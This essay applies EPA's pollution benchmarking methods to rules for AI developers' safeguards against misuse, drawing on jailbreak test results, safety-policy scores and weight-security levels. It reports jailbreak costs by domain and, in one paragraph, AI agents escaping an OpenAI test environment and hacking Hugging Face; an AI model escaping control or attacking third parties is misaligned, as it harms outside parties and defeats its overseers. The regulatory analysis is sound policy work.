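Even the cleanest plant pollutes more on some days than on others. Cole (2011), in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants (NESHAP) Maximum Achievable Control Technology*, explains how EPA dealt with this for coal- and oil-fired power plants. If EPA had set the limits at the best plants' average emissions, those plants could have exceeded them half the time or more. It therefore set the limits at a level that the best plants should stay below 99% of the time. When test results follow a normal distribution, the formula is

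limit = mean + t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

The mean is the average emission level of the best performers, and s is the standard deviation of their test results. EPA has results from n test runs, and a future compliance test will average m runs. The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table and is larger when n is smaller.

This can make the limit based on the best plant weaker than the one based on a group. In the invented example below, a compliance test has three runs.

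| Basis of the limit | Past test runs | Mean emissions | Standard deviation | t | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best kiln | 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6.96 | 7.7 |
| Best five kilns | 15 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.62 | 4.7 |

The best kiln emits a third less than the group, but its limit is more than 60% higher than the group's. EPA has only three runs from that kiln, so it must allow a wide margin for results it hasn't seen.

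When EPA regulated industrial boilers, NACAA found that in most subcategories the floor for new boilers, based on the single best one, was weaker than the floor for existing boilers. EPA replaced the limit for new boilers with the one for existing boilers in 24 subcategories. NACAA thought this was still wrong, because the best boiler must be cleaner than the average of a group that includes it. Cole records that EPA had made the same kind of substitution for some power plant limits.

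NACAA also objected that EPA's standard deviation combined changes in each boiler's emissions over time with differences between boilers. A group of top performers with widely differing emissions therefore gets a large allowance for variation, even if each boiler's emissions are constant. NACAA found that in many categories almost every boiler already met the resulting limit, so the rule created paperwork without reducing pollution.

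In *Cement Kiln*, the D.C. Circuit held that a floor may allow for variation by reflecting the best source's performance under the worst reasonably foreseeable conditions. But EPA could not simply use the worst performers' emissions to estimate how much the best performers vary.

The same problem arises in tests of AI safeguards. After 1,000 random attacks on Claude without a universal jailbreak, FAR.AI could put the rate at no more than about 0.3%. After 100, the bound would have been about 3%. Gemini's measured rate was 1.8%, so if developers had to match Claude, with an allowance for chance, Gemini would fail under the bound from the longer test and pass under the bound from the shorter one. A regulator that uses the leader's results has to test the leader thoroughly, or the allowance will cover most of the difference between the leader and everyone else.

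### Subcategories

Section 112 allows EPA to distinguish between classes, types and sizes of sources, and each subcategory gets its own floor. EPA can't take account of a plant's difficulties when it calculates a floor, but it can use subcategories to compare the plant only with others that share those difficulties.

The power plant rule had seven subcategories. One covered 36 units that burn low-grade coal near the mine it comes from. According to Cole, EPA had mercury data for 11 of these units and based their floor on the best two. EPA then set a limit stricter than the floor, but it was still 4.0 pounds of mercury per trillion British thermal units of heat, compared with 1.2 for existing units that burn other coal. Another subcategory contained only two plants, which run on gas made from coal, so both counted as best performers.

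How finely EPA should divide plants into subcategories is disputed. In a 2007 opinion published with the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Judge Williams thought that keeping the floor close to what is achievable was a legitimate reason to create a subcategory, as long as the division was reasonable. NACAA accepted four broad groups of boilers based on fuel but criticised EPA for splitting them into 38. EPA had designed its tests before it settled on those groups, so it had very little data for some and no mercury data for one. Narrow groups also make it easier for a dirty plant to look good, because the cleaner plants may all be in another group.

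### The formulas applied to nine AI developers

The nine overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, which range from Anthropic's 2.66 to Mistral's 0.33, can illustrate how much the choice of formula matters. They are not proposed standards, because the index covers much more than safeguards.

| Formula | Required score | Developers that already meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 2.66 | Anthropic |
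| Average of the best five | 1.83 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Median of all nine | 0.88 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai |

The best five scores average 1.83, about a C-. The median is the fifth score, Z.ai's D-. Six developers would have to improve under the best-five formula and four under the median.

With nine developers, the formula for large industries hardly differs from a leading-developer benchmark. Twelve percent of nine is 1.08, which rounds to one developer, so the floor would be the top developer's score. EPA, however, rounded up to two when it took 12% of 11 power plants. Rounding up here would make the floor 2.47, the average of Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores, and only Anthropic would meet it.

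The best-five formula has the opposite problem, because five developers are most of this industry. The average of the "best" five includes Z.ai's 0.88. Without it, the average of the other four would be 2.07, and Google DeepMind, with 2.01, would fail. The number five has no special significance, so a rule for AI would need a reason for choosing it.

Subcategories would distort the results further. If a regulator treated the five American-owned developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) as a separate group, the average of the best five would cover the whole group and come to 1.78. The group's median is Google DeepMind's 2.01, so the median would be the stricter benchmark. The standard for the other four developers would be their average, 0.64. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would pass it easily, although both fall far short of the 1.83 they would need if all nine developers were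 grouped together.

### New models and deployed models

The Clean Air Act's stricter treatment of new sources suits AI well. EPA justifies the similar rule in the Clean Water Act by pointing out that the builder of a new plant can choose the best processes and treatment from the start. A developer about to train a model likewise has options, such as filtering the training data, that it loses once the model is deployed. A regulator could therefore apply the leading-developer benchmark to new models and something closer to the average-of-best benchmark to models already in use.

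The distinction would have a different effect in AI, though. A kiln can run for decades under a lenient rule for existing kilns, but developers replace their flagship models within months, so most use would soon fall under the stricter rule. Developers would also have a reason to describe a new model as an update to an old one. The Clean Air Act deals with this problem by applying the new-source standard to anyone who rebuilds a major source. A smaller change that significantly raises emissions triggers the existing-source standard. The equivalent trigger for AI might be a significant increase in dangerous capabilities.

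A much faster version of the Clean Water Act's timetable could also work for AI. A regulator could at first require developers to match the average of the best developers' results, and announce a date for moving the standard closer to the leader's result. This would give developers time to prepare.

Measurement is much harder to carry over to AI safeguards. Power companies reported their emissions in various units, and Cole describes how EPA converted them all to pounds per unit of heat or electricity. EPA can't enforce a numerical limit on water pollution without an approved test method. NACAA cites EPA estimates that pollution tests have errors of 15% to 50%, but a regulator and a factory owner who disagree about a reading still agree on the unit, such as pounds of mercury.

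Safeguards have no such unit. The index scores are averages of experts' grades, and the Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the experts disagreed. The number of universal jailbreaks is a better measure, but it depends so much on the tester's choices that two competent testers could rank the same developers differently, so a developer that failed would have good grounds for complaint.

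Section 112 lets EPA require particular equipment or working practices instead of a numerical limit when it can't practicably measure the pollution. EPA tried this with ceramics kilns, but the D.C. Circuit rejected it in 2007 because EPA merely lacked data and had never found that measuring the emissions was impracticable. Model weight security would probably qualify for such an exception, since nobody can safely measure how often real spies would manage to steal a model. Jailbreak resistance probably would not, because FAR.AI tested four developers' models for it in a matter of weeks.

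## Comparing single safeguards or whole developers

An AI developer runs several safeguards, much as a kiln emits several pollutants, so a regulator who wants everyone to match the best must choose between two benchmarks. A composite benchmark uses the best performer on each safeguard, while a whole-developer benchmark uses the best performer overall. The figures below are invented.

| Developer | Harmful requests stopped | Weight security | Users vetted before they get the riskiest capabilities | Time to close an abusive account |
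|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | SL2 | 50% | 72 hours |
| Q | 80% | SL3 | 0% | 4 hours |
| R | 70% | SL2 | 100% | 24 hours |
| Best on each | 95% | SL3 | 100% | 4 hours |
| Median on each | 80% | SL2 | 50% | 24 hours |

None of the three developers meets the composite of the best results. Q comes closest, meeting two of the four requirements. No developer meets all four medians either, because P takes too long to close accounts, Q vets nobody and R stops too few requests. So even a composite of typical practice can set a standard that no real developer meets.

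A whole-developer benchmark always describes a real company, but someone has to choose which one. If they choose Q, P could pass despite its weaker weight security and slower account closures, as long as its classifiers and vetting made up for them. Anthropic's policy uses both kinds of comparison, with one clause about single measures and another about overall posture.

### SaferAI's study of twelve policies

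Real safety policies show a similar gap between the best company and a composite. SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, examined the policies that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored each policy on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, and a firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

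The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds and models dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which thresholds trigger stronger protection. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also combined the highest score any company achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling" of 51%. A company that adopted the best practice on every criterion would therefore score 1.5 times as high as Anthropic and almost three times the median.

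| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling | Gap between median and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% | 11 points |

The gap is largest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may still be under development. Few companies have adopted those practices, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

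The 28% ceiling for risk analysis looks too low. It equals OpenAI's own score, which would be correct only if no other company outscored OpenAI on any criterion in that dimension. But G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% for stating how secure a model must be at each level of capability, while OpenAI scored 10%. The four dimensions count equally, so the overall 51% is probably somewhat low too.

Some of the best practices come from companies with poor overall scores. Cohere came last overall but scored highest on prioritising the most severe and likely risks, with 75%. Amazon scored 18% overall but led on weight security measures with 74%, compared with Anthropic's 40%, because it gave nearly three pages of detail and named particular encryption standards. A benchmark that required companies only to match Anthropic as a whole would not require them to adopt these stronger practices from Amazon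 and Cohere.

All these scores measure written commitments, not what companies do. For example, xAI promised in its policy to share model test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports them. A policy can score well for having capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model. Companies lose points if they don't write down their good practices. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy, which came third.

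The 51% therefore measures how good a policy document could be if its author copied the best passages from the other eleven. Stelling and colleagues argue that one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against claims that the commitment is impractical. That's reasonable for a single measure. It is weaker evidence that all the measures are practical together, because safeguards are much harder to combine than paragraphs, and no company has promised all of them at once, let alone implemented them.

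Combining policies also wouldn't fill the gaps they share. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, so a composite of their promises would be almost as vague on this point as each one is now.

### Pollution limits that no boiler met

EPA calculates a separate floor for each pollutant, using the plants that emit the least of it. Industry objected that no existing plant meets all the resulting limits at once.

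The D.C. Circuit touched on this question in 2013, when sewage agencies and the Sierra Club challenged EPA's limits for incinerators that burn sewage sludge. Sentelle (2013), in *National Association of Clean Water Agencies v. Environmental Protection Agency*, recorded EPA's long-standing view that the law requires a limit for each pollutant and so supports a separate floor for each. The court did not rule on that view. Sentelle wrote that EPA's statistics seemed to model "an imaginary incinerator" from the test results of the best 12%, which he thought might be lawful if EPA explained it properly. The court sent parts of the method back for a better explanation and left the limits in force.

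The D.C. Circuit decided this question in *American Forest and Paper Assn v. EPA* (2016), better known as *U.S. Sugar v. EPA*. EPA had found that some boilers and waste incinerators were among the best at controlling one pollutant and among the worst at controlling another, so it based the floor for fine particles on one unit or group of units and the floor for hydrogen chloride on another. In at least two subcategories of boilers, no boiler had met all the resulting limits. Of 28 small, remote incinerators, two met every limit for existing units and none met every limit for new ones.

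The companies pointed out that the law refers to the best controlled "unit". They argued that EPA had to find the best unit overall and use its emissions of every pollutant, even where other units did better, and could not use a "hypothetical composite" of several units.

The court rejected this argument because the law doesn't specify how EPA should decide which unit is best. It also found problems with the two ways it could think of to rank units overall. EPA could add up each unit's emissions and choose the unit with the lowest total, but that unit might emit an unusually large amount of one pollutant. Every other unit would then get a lenient limit for that pollutant without a principled reason. Or EPA could give more weight to the riskiest pollutants, but Congress had not told it how to rank them and had based the floors on technology rather than risk.

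The companies had not shown that the limits were impossible to meet together. The court accepted that some technologies might be incompatible, and cited a senator's 1990 statement that EPA should then pick whichever is better overall for health and the environment. But the companies named no such technologies, and EPA had found no technical reason why a plant could not combine the controls. The court therefore held that the method was lawful even if few or no units had met every limit.

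The court found the law ambiguous and deferred to EPA's reasonable reading, without holding that EPA's method was the only lawful one. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine of deference in 2024, so a court considering the question afresh would have to decide for itself which reading is better.

The ruling doesn't quite support using the best developer on each safeguard as the benchmark. A pollutant corresponds to a type of harm, such as help with chemical weapons, and a safeguard corresponds to a filter or scrubber. EPA required the best results for each pollutant but did not make every boiler install the industry's best filter and best scrubber. The equivalent for AI would be to require the best protection against each type of harm and let developers choose their safeguards.

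### Safeguards that make up for one another

Each pollutant does its own damage, so a plant can't make up for extra mercury by emitting less of something else. But safeguards often protect against the same attack, so a strong one can make up for a weak one.

Suppose one developer's classifiers let 10% of attackers through and its account monitoring misses half of those, so 5% succeed. A second developer's classifiers let 20% through, but its monitoring misses only a fifth of those, so 4% succeed. The second developer protects the public better despite its worse classifier. A composite benchmark would require the better classifier and the better monitoring, which would reduce successful attacks to 2%. This assumes that attackers who fool the classifier are no harder for the monitors to spot than other attackers, which is optimistic. Going from 4% to 2% might be well worth the money if the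 harm is a pandemic but not if it is petty fraud.

SaferAI's scoring allows some substitution. For example, a company that does not test its own models thoroughly can still get full marks if its policy commits it to thorough testing by outsiders.

However, a developer can only make up for a weak safeguard with another one that the same attacker would have to get past. Excellent weight security won't stop a paying customer with a jailbreak, and classifiers and account monitoring are useless once a thief has the weights.

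Some safeguards also conflict. Outside testers may want direct access to a model's weights, but good weight security limits access to as few people as possible. Wrongly blocked requests also add up across safeguards. If three safeguards each block 5% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they block about 14%. A developer may be able to use the strictest classifier in the industry only because its refusal training is relatively relaxed. Combining that classifier with another developer's strict refusal training could make a model annoying to use without making it much safer.

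Limited money and staff are a less convincing reason to judge developers as a whole. A developer that spends heavily on classifiers does have less to spend on weight security, but P in the invented example may take 72 hours to close an abusive account because it never tried to be faster, not because its classifiers used up the budget. The D.C. Circuit similarly did not find difficulty alone persuasive.

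### What an overall score hides

Judging developers as a whole lets one safeguard substitute for another, but it requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can decide who leads. In SaferAI's study, Anthropic beats OpenAI by one percentage point because of Anthropic's high governance score. Without governance, OpenAI would average about 33% and Anthropic about 29%. It's hard to say how much governance should count, and every developer has a reason to favour the weights that suit it.

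Indexes also rank developers in different orders. Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in SaferAI's study, while the Future of Life Institute's index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their focus on explicit commitments, since other indexes also count work such as safety research and model cards. Both approaches are defensible, but a rule that required every developer to match the best one overall would depend heavily on which index the regulator picked.

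An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. xAI scored 5% for risk treatment, the lowest of the twelve companies. It still came joint eighth overall, ahead of three companies, because it scored 22% for risk identification and 21% for risk analysis. Identifying and analysing a risk, such as someone using AI to make a biological weapon, is useful but doesn't prevent it.

### Safeguard levels and risk domains

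The Centre for the Governance of AI's 2026 paper, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, proposes a way to make these comparisons less arbitrary. It recommends that developers test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the results for each category of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Developers would also report how easily attackers can get past the safeguards and what the model can do after a successful attack.

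GovAI wants a separate report for each major deployment, because a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. This is a problem for whole-developer benchmarks, because a company with excellent safeguards in its own app and poor ones on a partner's cloud service has no single level of protection. Attackers will prefer the cloud service.

GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine the results for all of a deployment's safeguards and help judge whether they are adequate against different kinds of attacker. It calls these levels composite, but each would describe one real deployment, so they are closer to a whole-developer benchmark on a smaller scale. They could allow developers to substitute one safeguard for another. For example, one deployment might stop a trained biologist with strict classifiers, and another might do it by vetting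 users and monitoring them closely. GovAI similarly recommends that developers who relax a model's restrictions for vetted researchers add other oversight to compensate.

Like RAND's levels for weight security, these levels rate safeguards by the attackers they would stop. Somebody still has to judge which combinations of safeguards would stop which attackers, and the evidence for that is thin. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly test the model and its built-in safeguards, not other measures such as access controls and monitoring after release. A level would therefore combine several rough estimates. Sentelle saw the same danger in EPA's rule for sludge incinerators, where two estimates might each be reasonable alone but too imprecise together. The levels are also a preliminary idea, and the report that proposes them has not been formally peer reviewed.

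Comparing developers by risk domain is a middle course, and probably the best of these options for now. A regulator would identify the best protection any developer achieves in each of three domains, biological misuse, chemical misuse and cyberattacks, and require the others to match it with whatever safeguards they choose. A developer could then make up for a weaker biology classifier with better monitoring in that domain, but could not use strong biology safeguards to make up for weak chemical ones. Weight security would need its own category, because anyone who steals the weights gets the model's abilities in every domain.

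FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in biology but many in other domains. On that test, Grok would match the leaders in biology and fail elsewhere, whereas an average over all five domains would hide both results.

Even when the benchmark is set by the leader in each domain, no single developer may match all of the leaders. This is less of a problem than when the benchmark is set by the leader on each safeguard, because chemistry and cyber safeguards mostly make mistakes on different harmless requests. A regulator could also follow the D.C. Circuit and make an exception only for a developer that can show two requirements are incompatible.

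The domains should be fairly broad, however, because test results vary by chance. Suppose three developers each stop 90% of harmful requests, and their test results vary with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The best of the three results will average about 92.5%, so the benchmark will be higher than any of them really achieves. Dividing biology into ten categories without adding test requests would make this worse, because each category's results would be based on fewer requests and vary more. GovAI's detailed categories are useful for reporting, but a benchmark that took the best result in each would partly reward luck.

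## The argument for the leading developer's safeguards

The case for holding every developer to the strongest safeguards in the industry has four steps.

1. Attackers can switch from one developer's model to another's.
2. The public is therefore only as safe as the weakest safeguards on any model that attackers can reach and that is capable enough for their purpose.
3. Raising the laggards to the leader's level raises that minimum.
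4. The leader already runs its safeguards, so the level is feasible.

Some developers accept much of this. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that its measures will effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly says that if one developer paused to install safeguards while the others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Both companies have an interest in this view, since it gives them a reason not to get too far ahead of their rivals on safeguards.

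### Whether attackers switch

FAR.AI expects an attacker who meets a refusal to try several other models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race in which the attacker may give up, settle for something less severe or attract the attention of security staff before finding a model whose safeguards fail. Switching companies seems easy enough. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic blocks accounts based in China, yet everyone he knows there has an Anthropic account, because resellers make it cheap to get round the ban. This is only an anecdote, but someone who can get a blocked account can probably open an ordinary one with a rival.

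Still, some attackers will just use the chatbot they already have. To see how much this matters, imagine 100 attackers and four developers that stop 95%, 95%, 60% and 50% of them.

| What the attackers do | Successes now | One 95% developer improves to 99% | The 50% developer improves to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 go to each developer and stay there | 25 | 24 | 14 |
| All go to the weakest developer | 50 | 50 | 40 |
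| All try the four developers in turn | 73 | 72 | 49 |

The last row assumes that each attempt is independent, which overstates the number of successes if the same skilled attackers beat every model. Improving the weakest developer's safeguards helps most in every row, partly because they have much more room to improve, so the case for improving them holds even if some attackers don't switch models. Further effort by the strongest developer is wasted only in the middle row.

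Attackers also care about what a model can do. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that they can choose between weaker open-weight models with no safeguards and stronger proprietary models with significant safety training. Open-weight models had historically trailed proprietary ones by at least six months. An unguarded model sets the minimum only for harms it can help with, so the minimum has to be worked out separately for each level of capability. An attacker might also use the unguarded model for the openly harmful steps and the stronger one for difficult steps that look innocent, and matching the leader's classifiers would do less against that.

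### The lowest price

FAR.AI's cost estimates allow a rough calculation of what raising the laggards' safeguards would achieve. The table below shows the lowest cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search in any of the four models FAR.AI tested. It assumes an attacker who screens attacks cheaply and stops at the first success.

| Domain | Lowest price now | If Grok alone matched Claude | If Grok and Gemini both matched Claude |
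|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

If Anthropic made Claude ten times harder to break, the figures in the first column would not change. If xAI alone caught up, the lowest price would rise only two- or threefold in the four domains where Grok broke, because attackers would switch to Gemini. If Google caught up as well, the price would rise at least another 24-fold. Most of the benefit comes when the last laggard improves, so exempting a single developer could forfeit most of it.

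The same reasoning doesn't justify demanding more of Grok or Gemini in biology, at least on this test. Gleave gives three reasons for the biology result: developers started with biology, their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and the line between harmful and legitimate requests is clearer there than in chemistry. The first two suggest that lagging developers can strengthen their safeguards in a domain when they decide to, but the third suggests that chemistry will be harder.

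Doing the calculation by domain makes sense because the attackers differ. Gleave points out that people who build ransomware don't usually build bombs. An easy cyber jailbreak for Grok doesn't help someone who wants a pathogen.

The minimum in the table covers only four models, though. If a capable model that FAR.AI didn't test is easier to break, attackers can use it instead. Gleave himself expects that if all American developers adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models. The gain from strengthening Grok's and Gemini's safeguards therefore depends on how much less useful the next available model is to attackers.

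### The right common level

Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) distinguished public goods for which everyone gets only the smallest amount that any individual provides (the weakest-link rule) from those for which everyone gets the largest (the best-shot rule). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the distinction to computer security, using the walls of a city as an illustration. If the defence is only as good as the lowest point of the wall, making one stretch higher than the rest adds no protection.

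Under the weakest-link rule, Varian shows, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines everyone's protection. The others have no reason to do more. With two parties, the best common level of effort, x, satisfies

(v₁ + v₂) × P′(x) = c₁ + c₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values the two parties place on the system working, c₁ and c₂ are their costs per unit of effort, and P′(x) is how much an extra unit of effort by both raises the probability that it works. The parties should raise their common level of effort until the combined benefit of a little more equals its combined cost. Varian finds that making parties pay for every failure won't generally achieve this. The law needs a standard of due care, with liability for those who fall below it.

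A safeguard benchmark is a standard of that kind, so this is good support for having one. It is weaker support for setting the benchmark at the leader's level, because Varian derives the standard from everyone's costs and benefits, not from what the best performer does. Suppose that bringing three laggards up to the leader's level would prevent $30 million of harm a year. This would be worthwhile if it cost each of them $5 million, or $15 million in total, but not if it cost each of them $12 million, or $36 million in total, even if the leader could easily afford its own safeguards.

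Developers with weaker safeguards may not catch up without a rule, because a developer whose model helps someone attack a hospital may bear very little of the harm. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule, presumably because they can see that their own contribution may decide the result. But players in such games share in the loss when the common level is low, which gives them a reason to contribute that a developer may largely lack.

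Another experiment, *All It Takes Is One* (2021), studied groups that had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. Uncertainty reduced their chances of success, especially under the weakest-link rule, and non-binding pledges improved those chances. AI developers don't know how much protection is enough either, so a definite benchmark could help by giving them a target. Pledges look less promising in this industry because four of the largest developers have weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

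Varian's model also has trouble explaining why Anthropic and OpenAI have safeguards far stronger than the weakest on the market. Both companies must benefit from the extra spending, perhaps through a better reputation, less legal risk or protection against attackers who don't switch to a less protected model. So although misuse is mostly a weakest-link problem, it isn't entirely one.

### What deployment proves

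FAR.AI argues that the leaders' work gives every other developer "a proven path" to the same protection. Deployment shows that a safeguard is feasible for at least one company, though copying it may cost another company more.

A leading developer's use of a safeguard doesn't prove that it works. Developers commonly attack their own models and train them to resist, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that attackers routinely devise new attacks that succeed against new models. It also cites some evidence that getting round safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. If a leader's classifier is expensive but easy to fool, requiring every developer to copy it would cost a lot without raising the minimum level of protection.

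FAR.AI's test partly answers this objection, because Timm and colleagues attacked the safeguards instead of just noting that they existed. But they left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and a determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks, according to the notes to Gleave's interview. Gleave is still fairly optimistic. After doubting for a decade that anyone would solve the problem, he now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs long, detailed help, because the model has to understand the harmful request and keep complying for thousands of tokens without triggering a monitor.

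He is more pessimistic where harmful and harmless work look alike. A developer can block a wide range of biology questions, though this annoys users somewhat (Claude Fable 5 handed his question about fermenting sake to an older model). It can't block coding requests as broadly, because writing malware that hides inside an operating system is much like writing an ordinary driver, and developers earn their money from coding. A leading-developer benchmark should therefore count a safeguard only after outsiders have tried to break it.

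The leader's own level may also be too low. Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two differ most for very capable models. For a model that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider set of uses. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to reliably jailbreak such a model or cause catastrophe with stolen weights. This would probably require security around RAND's SL4.

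A rival could therefore match Anthropic's plan and still fall short of what Anthropic thinks the industry needs. Anthropic says it can't commit to the higher level unconditionally while others don't. Other developers' weaker commitments thus lower Anthropic's own, and a benchmark based on Anthropic's plan would be lower as a result. A rule that bound every developer to the higher level would remove Anthropic's reason for holding back.

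### Stolen weights

The argument so far applies to people who misuse a model through its developer's service. But someone who steals the weights can run the model without its classifiers, so they have little reason to look for a developer with weak ones. They will generally prefer the most capable model they can steal.

Suppose developer X has the best model and protects it at SL3, while developer Y has an older model protected at SL2. A cybercrime syndicate could probably steal only Y's model. A leading intelligence agency could probably steal either, and would want X's. Raising Y to SL3 would keep out the syndicate, but only better security at X could stop the agency from stealing X's model. A leading-developer benchmark would require Y to make its improvement but require nothing more of X, because X already has the best security. To prevent theft, the developer with the most capable model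 may need to meet the strictest requirements, even if its security is already the best.

Google's recommendations follow this pattern. It recommends SL2, with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, for models that could significantly help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reasons that the people who would gain most from this help are unlikely to be capable thieves. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of Google's research teams. A thief with that last model and enough computing power might soon build something much more dangerous.

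The weakest-link argument still applies among equally capable models, however, because a thief can steal whichever has the worst protection. Google DeepMind (2025) called weight security a collective-action problem for this reason, and Google still says its recommended levels will be of limited use unless the whole field applies them. The sensible rule would be to set the same level of security for all models of similar capability, based on the thieves that developers have to keep out, and to raise it as capability rises. That level might be higher than any developer has reached.

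Theft can also lower the minimum level of protection against misuse. If a thief shares a stolen frontier model, it may become the least protected capable model that other attackers can get, however good every company's classifiers are.

### Harm from a developer's own agents

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gleave sees this mainly as a failure of control and internal monitoring, and stresses that Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. No attacker had picked the developer with the weakest safeguards, so the strength of xAI's safeguards had no effect on whether the attack happened or how much harm it did.

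With this sort of harm, each developer adds to the total by an amount that depends on how many agents it runs and what they can do, as well as on its safeguards. For example, the developer with the best safeguards might run 10 million agent tasks a day and have one serious incident per billion tasks, or about 3.7 a year. A developer with weaker safeguards might run 1 million tasks a day and have three incidents per billion, or about 1.1 a year. Bringing the second developer up to the leader's standard would prevent about 0.7 incidents a year. Halving the leader's rate would prevent about 1.8, but a leading-developer benchmark would not require the leader to improve.

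Under Google's framework, when the company judges whether the risk of a model being misused is acceptable, it may consider whether a rival's equally dangerous model has weaker safeguards. But the framework's list of factors for models that might act against their developers' wishes, or dangerously speed up AI research, does not include rivals' safeguards. That seems right, because another company's badly controlled agents don't make Google's any safer.

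The leading-developer benchmark is still useful here, because if one company monitors its agents well, others probably could too. But extra effort by the leader is no longer wasted, so a rule that only makes laggards catch up leaves out what may be the largest part of the problem.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI proposes a less demanding benchmark than matching the single best developer. Under its Minimal Standard, a model should have known defences, already widespread in the industry, against attacks that are easy to find. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that multiple frontier developers already run in production.

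These conditions determine how much the standard can reasonably demand, but the standard doesn't require any particular defence. A model passes if no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend defences such as monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal signals, filters on requests and answers, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions.

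A new defence illustrates how FAR.AI's conditions differ from a leading-developer benchmark. Suppose one developer starts running the defence in January and publishes a description in June, and a second developer adopts it in December. Under a leading-developer benchmark that moves with the industry, every developer would have to meet the new level in January. Under FAR.AI's conditions, the defence would count towards the benchmark only in December. If the first developer later dropped the defence while two others kept it, it would still count, but a benchmark tied to the leader might weaken.

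Waiting for a second developer to adopt a defence shows that it doesn't depend on one company's unusual budget or technology, and publication gives the others something to work from. But attackers can keep using models with weaker safeguards during the delay, and a developer can keep its best defence out of the standard indefinitely by never describing it.

FAR.AI's wording leaves some doubt about how common a defence has to be. If two out of five developers used a defence, that would satisfy "multiple" but hardly "widely deployed", and the median developer would still lack it. If "multiple" is enough, the standard can require considerably more than typical practice.

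Based on the July results, the current Minimal Standard also requires about as much as matching the leader would. Any model that passed, as Claude and GPT did, would equal the best result, and the lowest price would rise to the level in the last column of the table above. The two benchmarks would differ for attacks that adapt to the model, which FAR.AI postponed to a later version because they cost much more to run. If Claude resisted those attacks better than GPT, a leading-developer benchmark would require everyone to match Claude, while the current Minimal Standard would require nothing more. The Minimal Standard therefore gives up little protection against cheap, ready-made attacks, but it may give up a good deal against experts who have weeks to work.

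## The argument for typical industry practice

The main argument for holding developers to the median is that if most developers run a safeguard, an ordinary developer can probably afford it too. A safeguard that only one developer runs may depend on that company's budget, customers or engineers.

The median is also easier to plan for. A developer that starts training a model in January for release in June can look at what most competitors do and expect to be held to about the same standard. Under a leading-developer benchmark that moves with the industry, one competitor's new safeguard in May could put the June release in breach.

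Developers sometimes adopt safeguards that turn out to be useless, and a median stops one company's mistake from binding the rest. Imagine five developers, each with a 20% chance of adopting a particular useless safeguard. The chance that at least one adopts it, which is enough to bind everyone under a leading-developer benchmark, is about 67%. The chance that at least three adopt it, as a median would require, is about 6%. Developers copy one another, so the real difference would be smaller. A median also stops one company's good safeguard from binding the rest. If each developer has a 50% chance of adopting an excellent safeguard, the chance that at least one adopts it is about 97%, but the chance that a majority do is only 50%.

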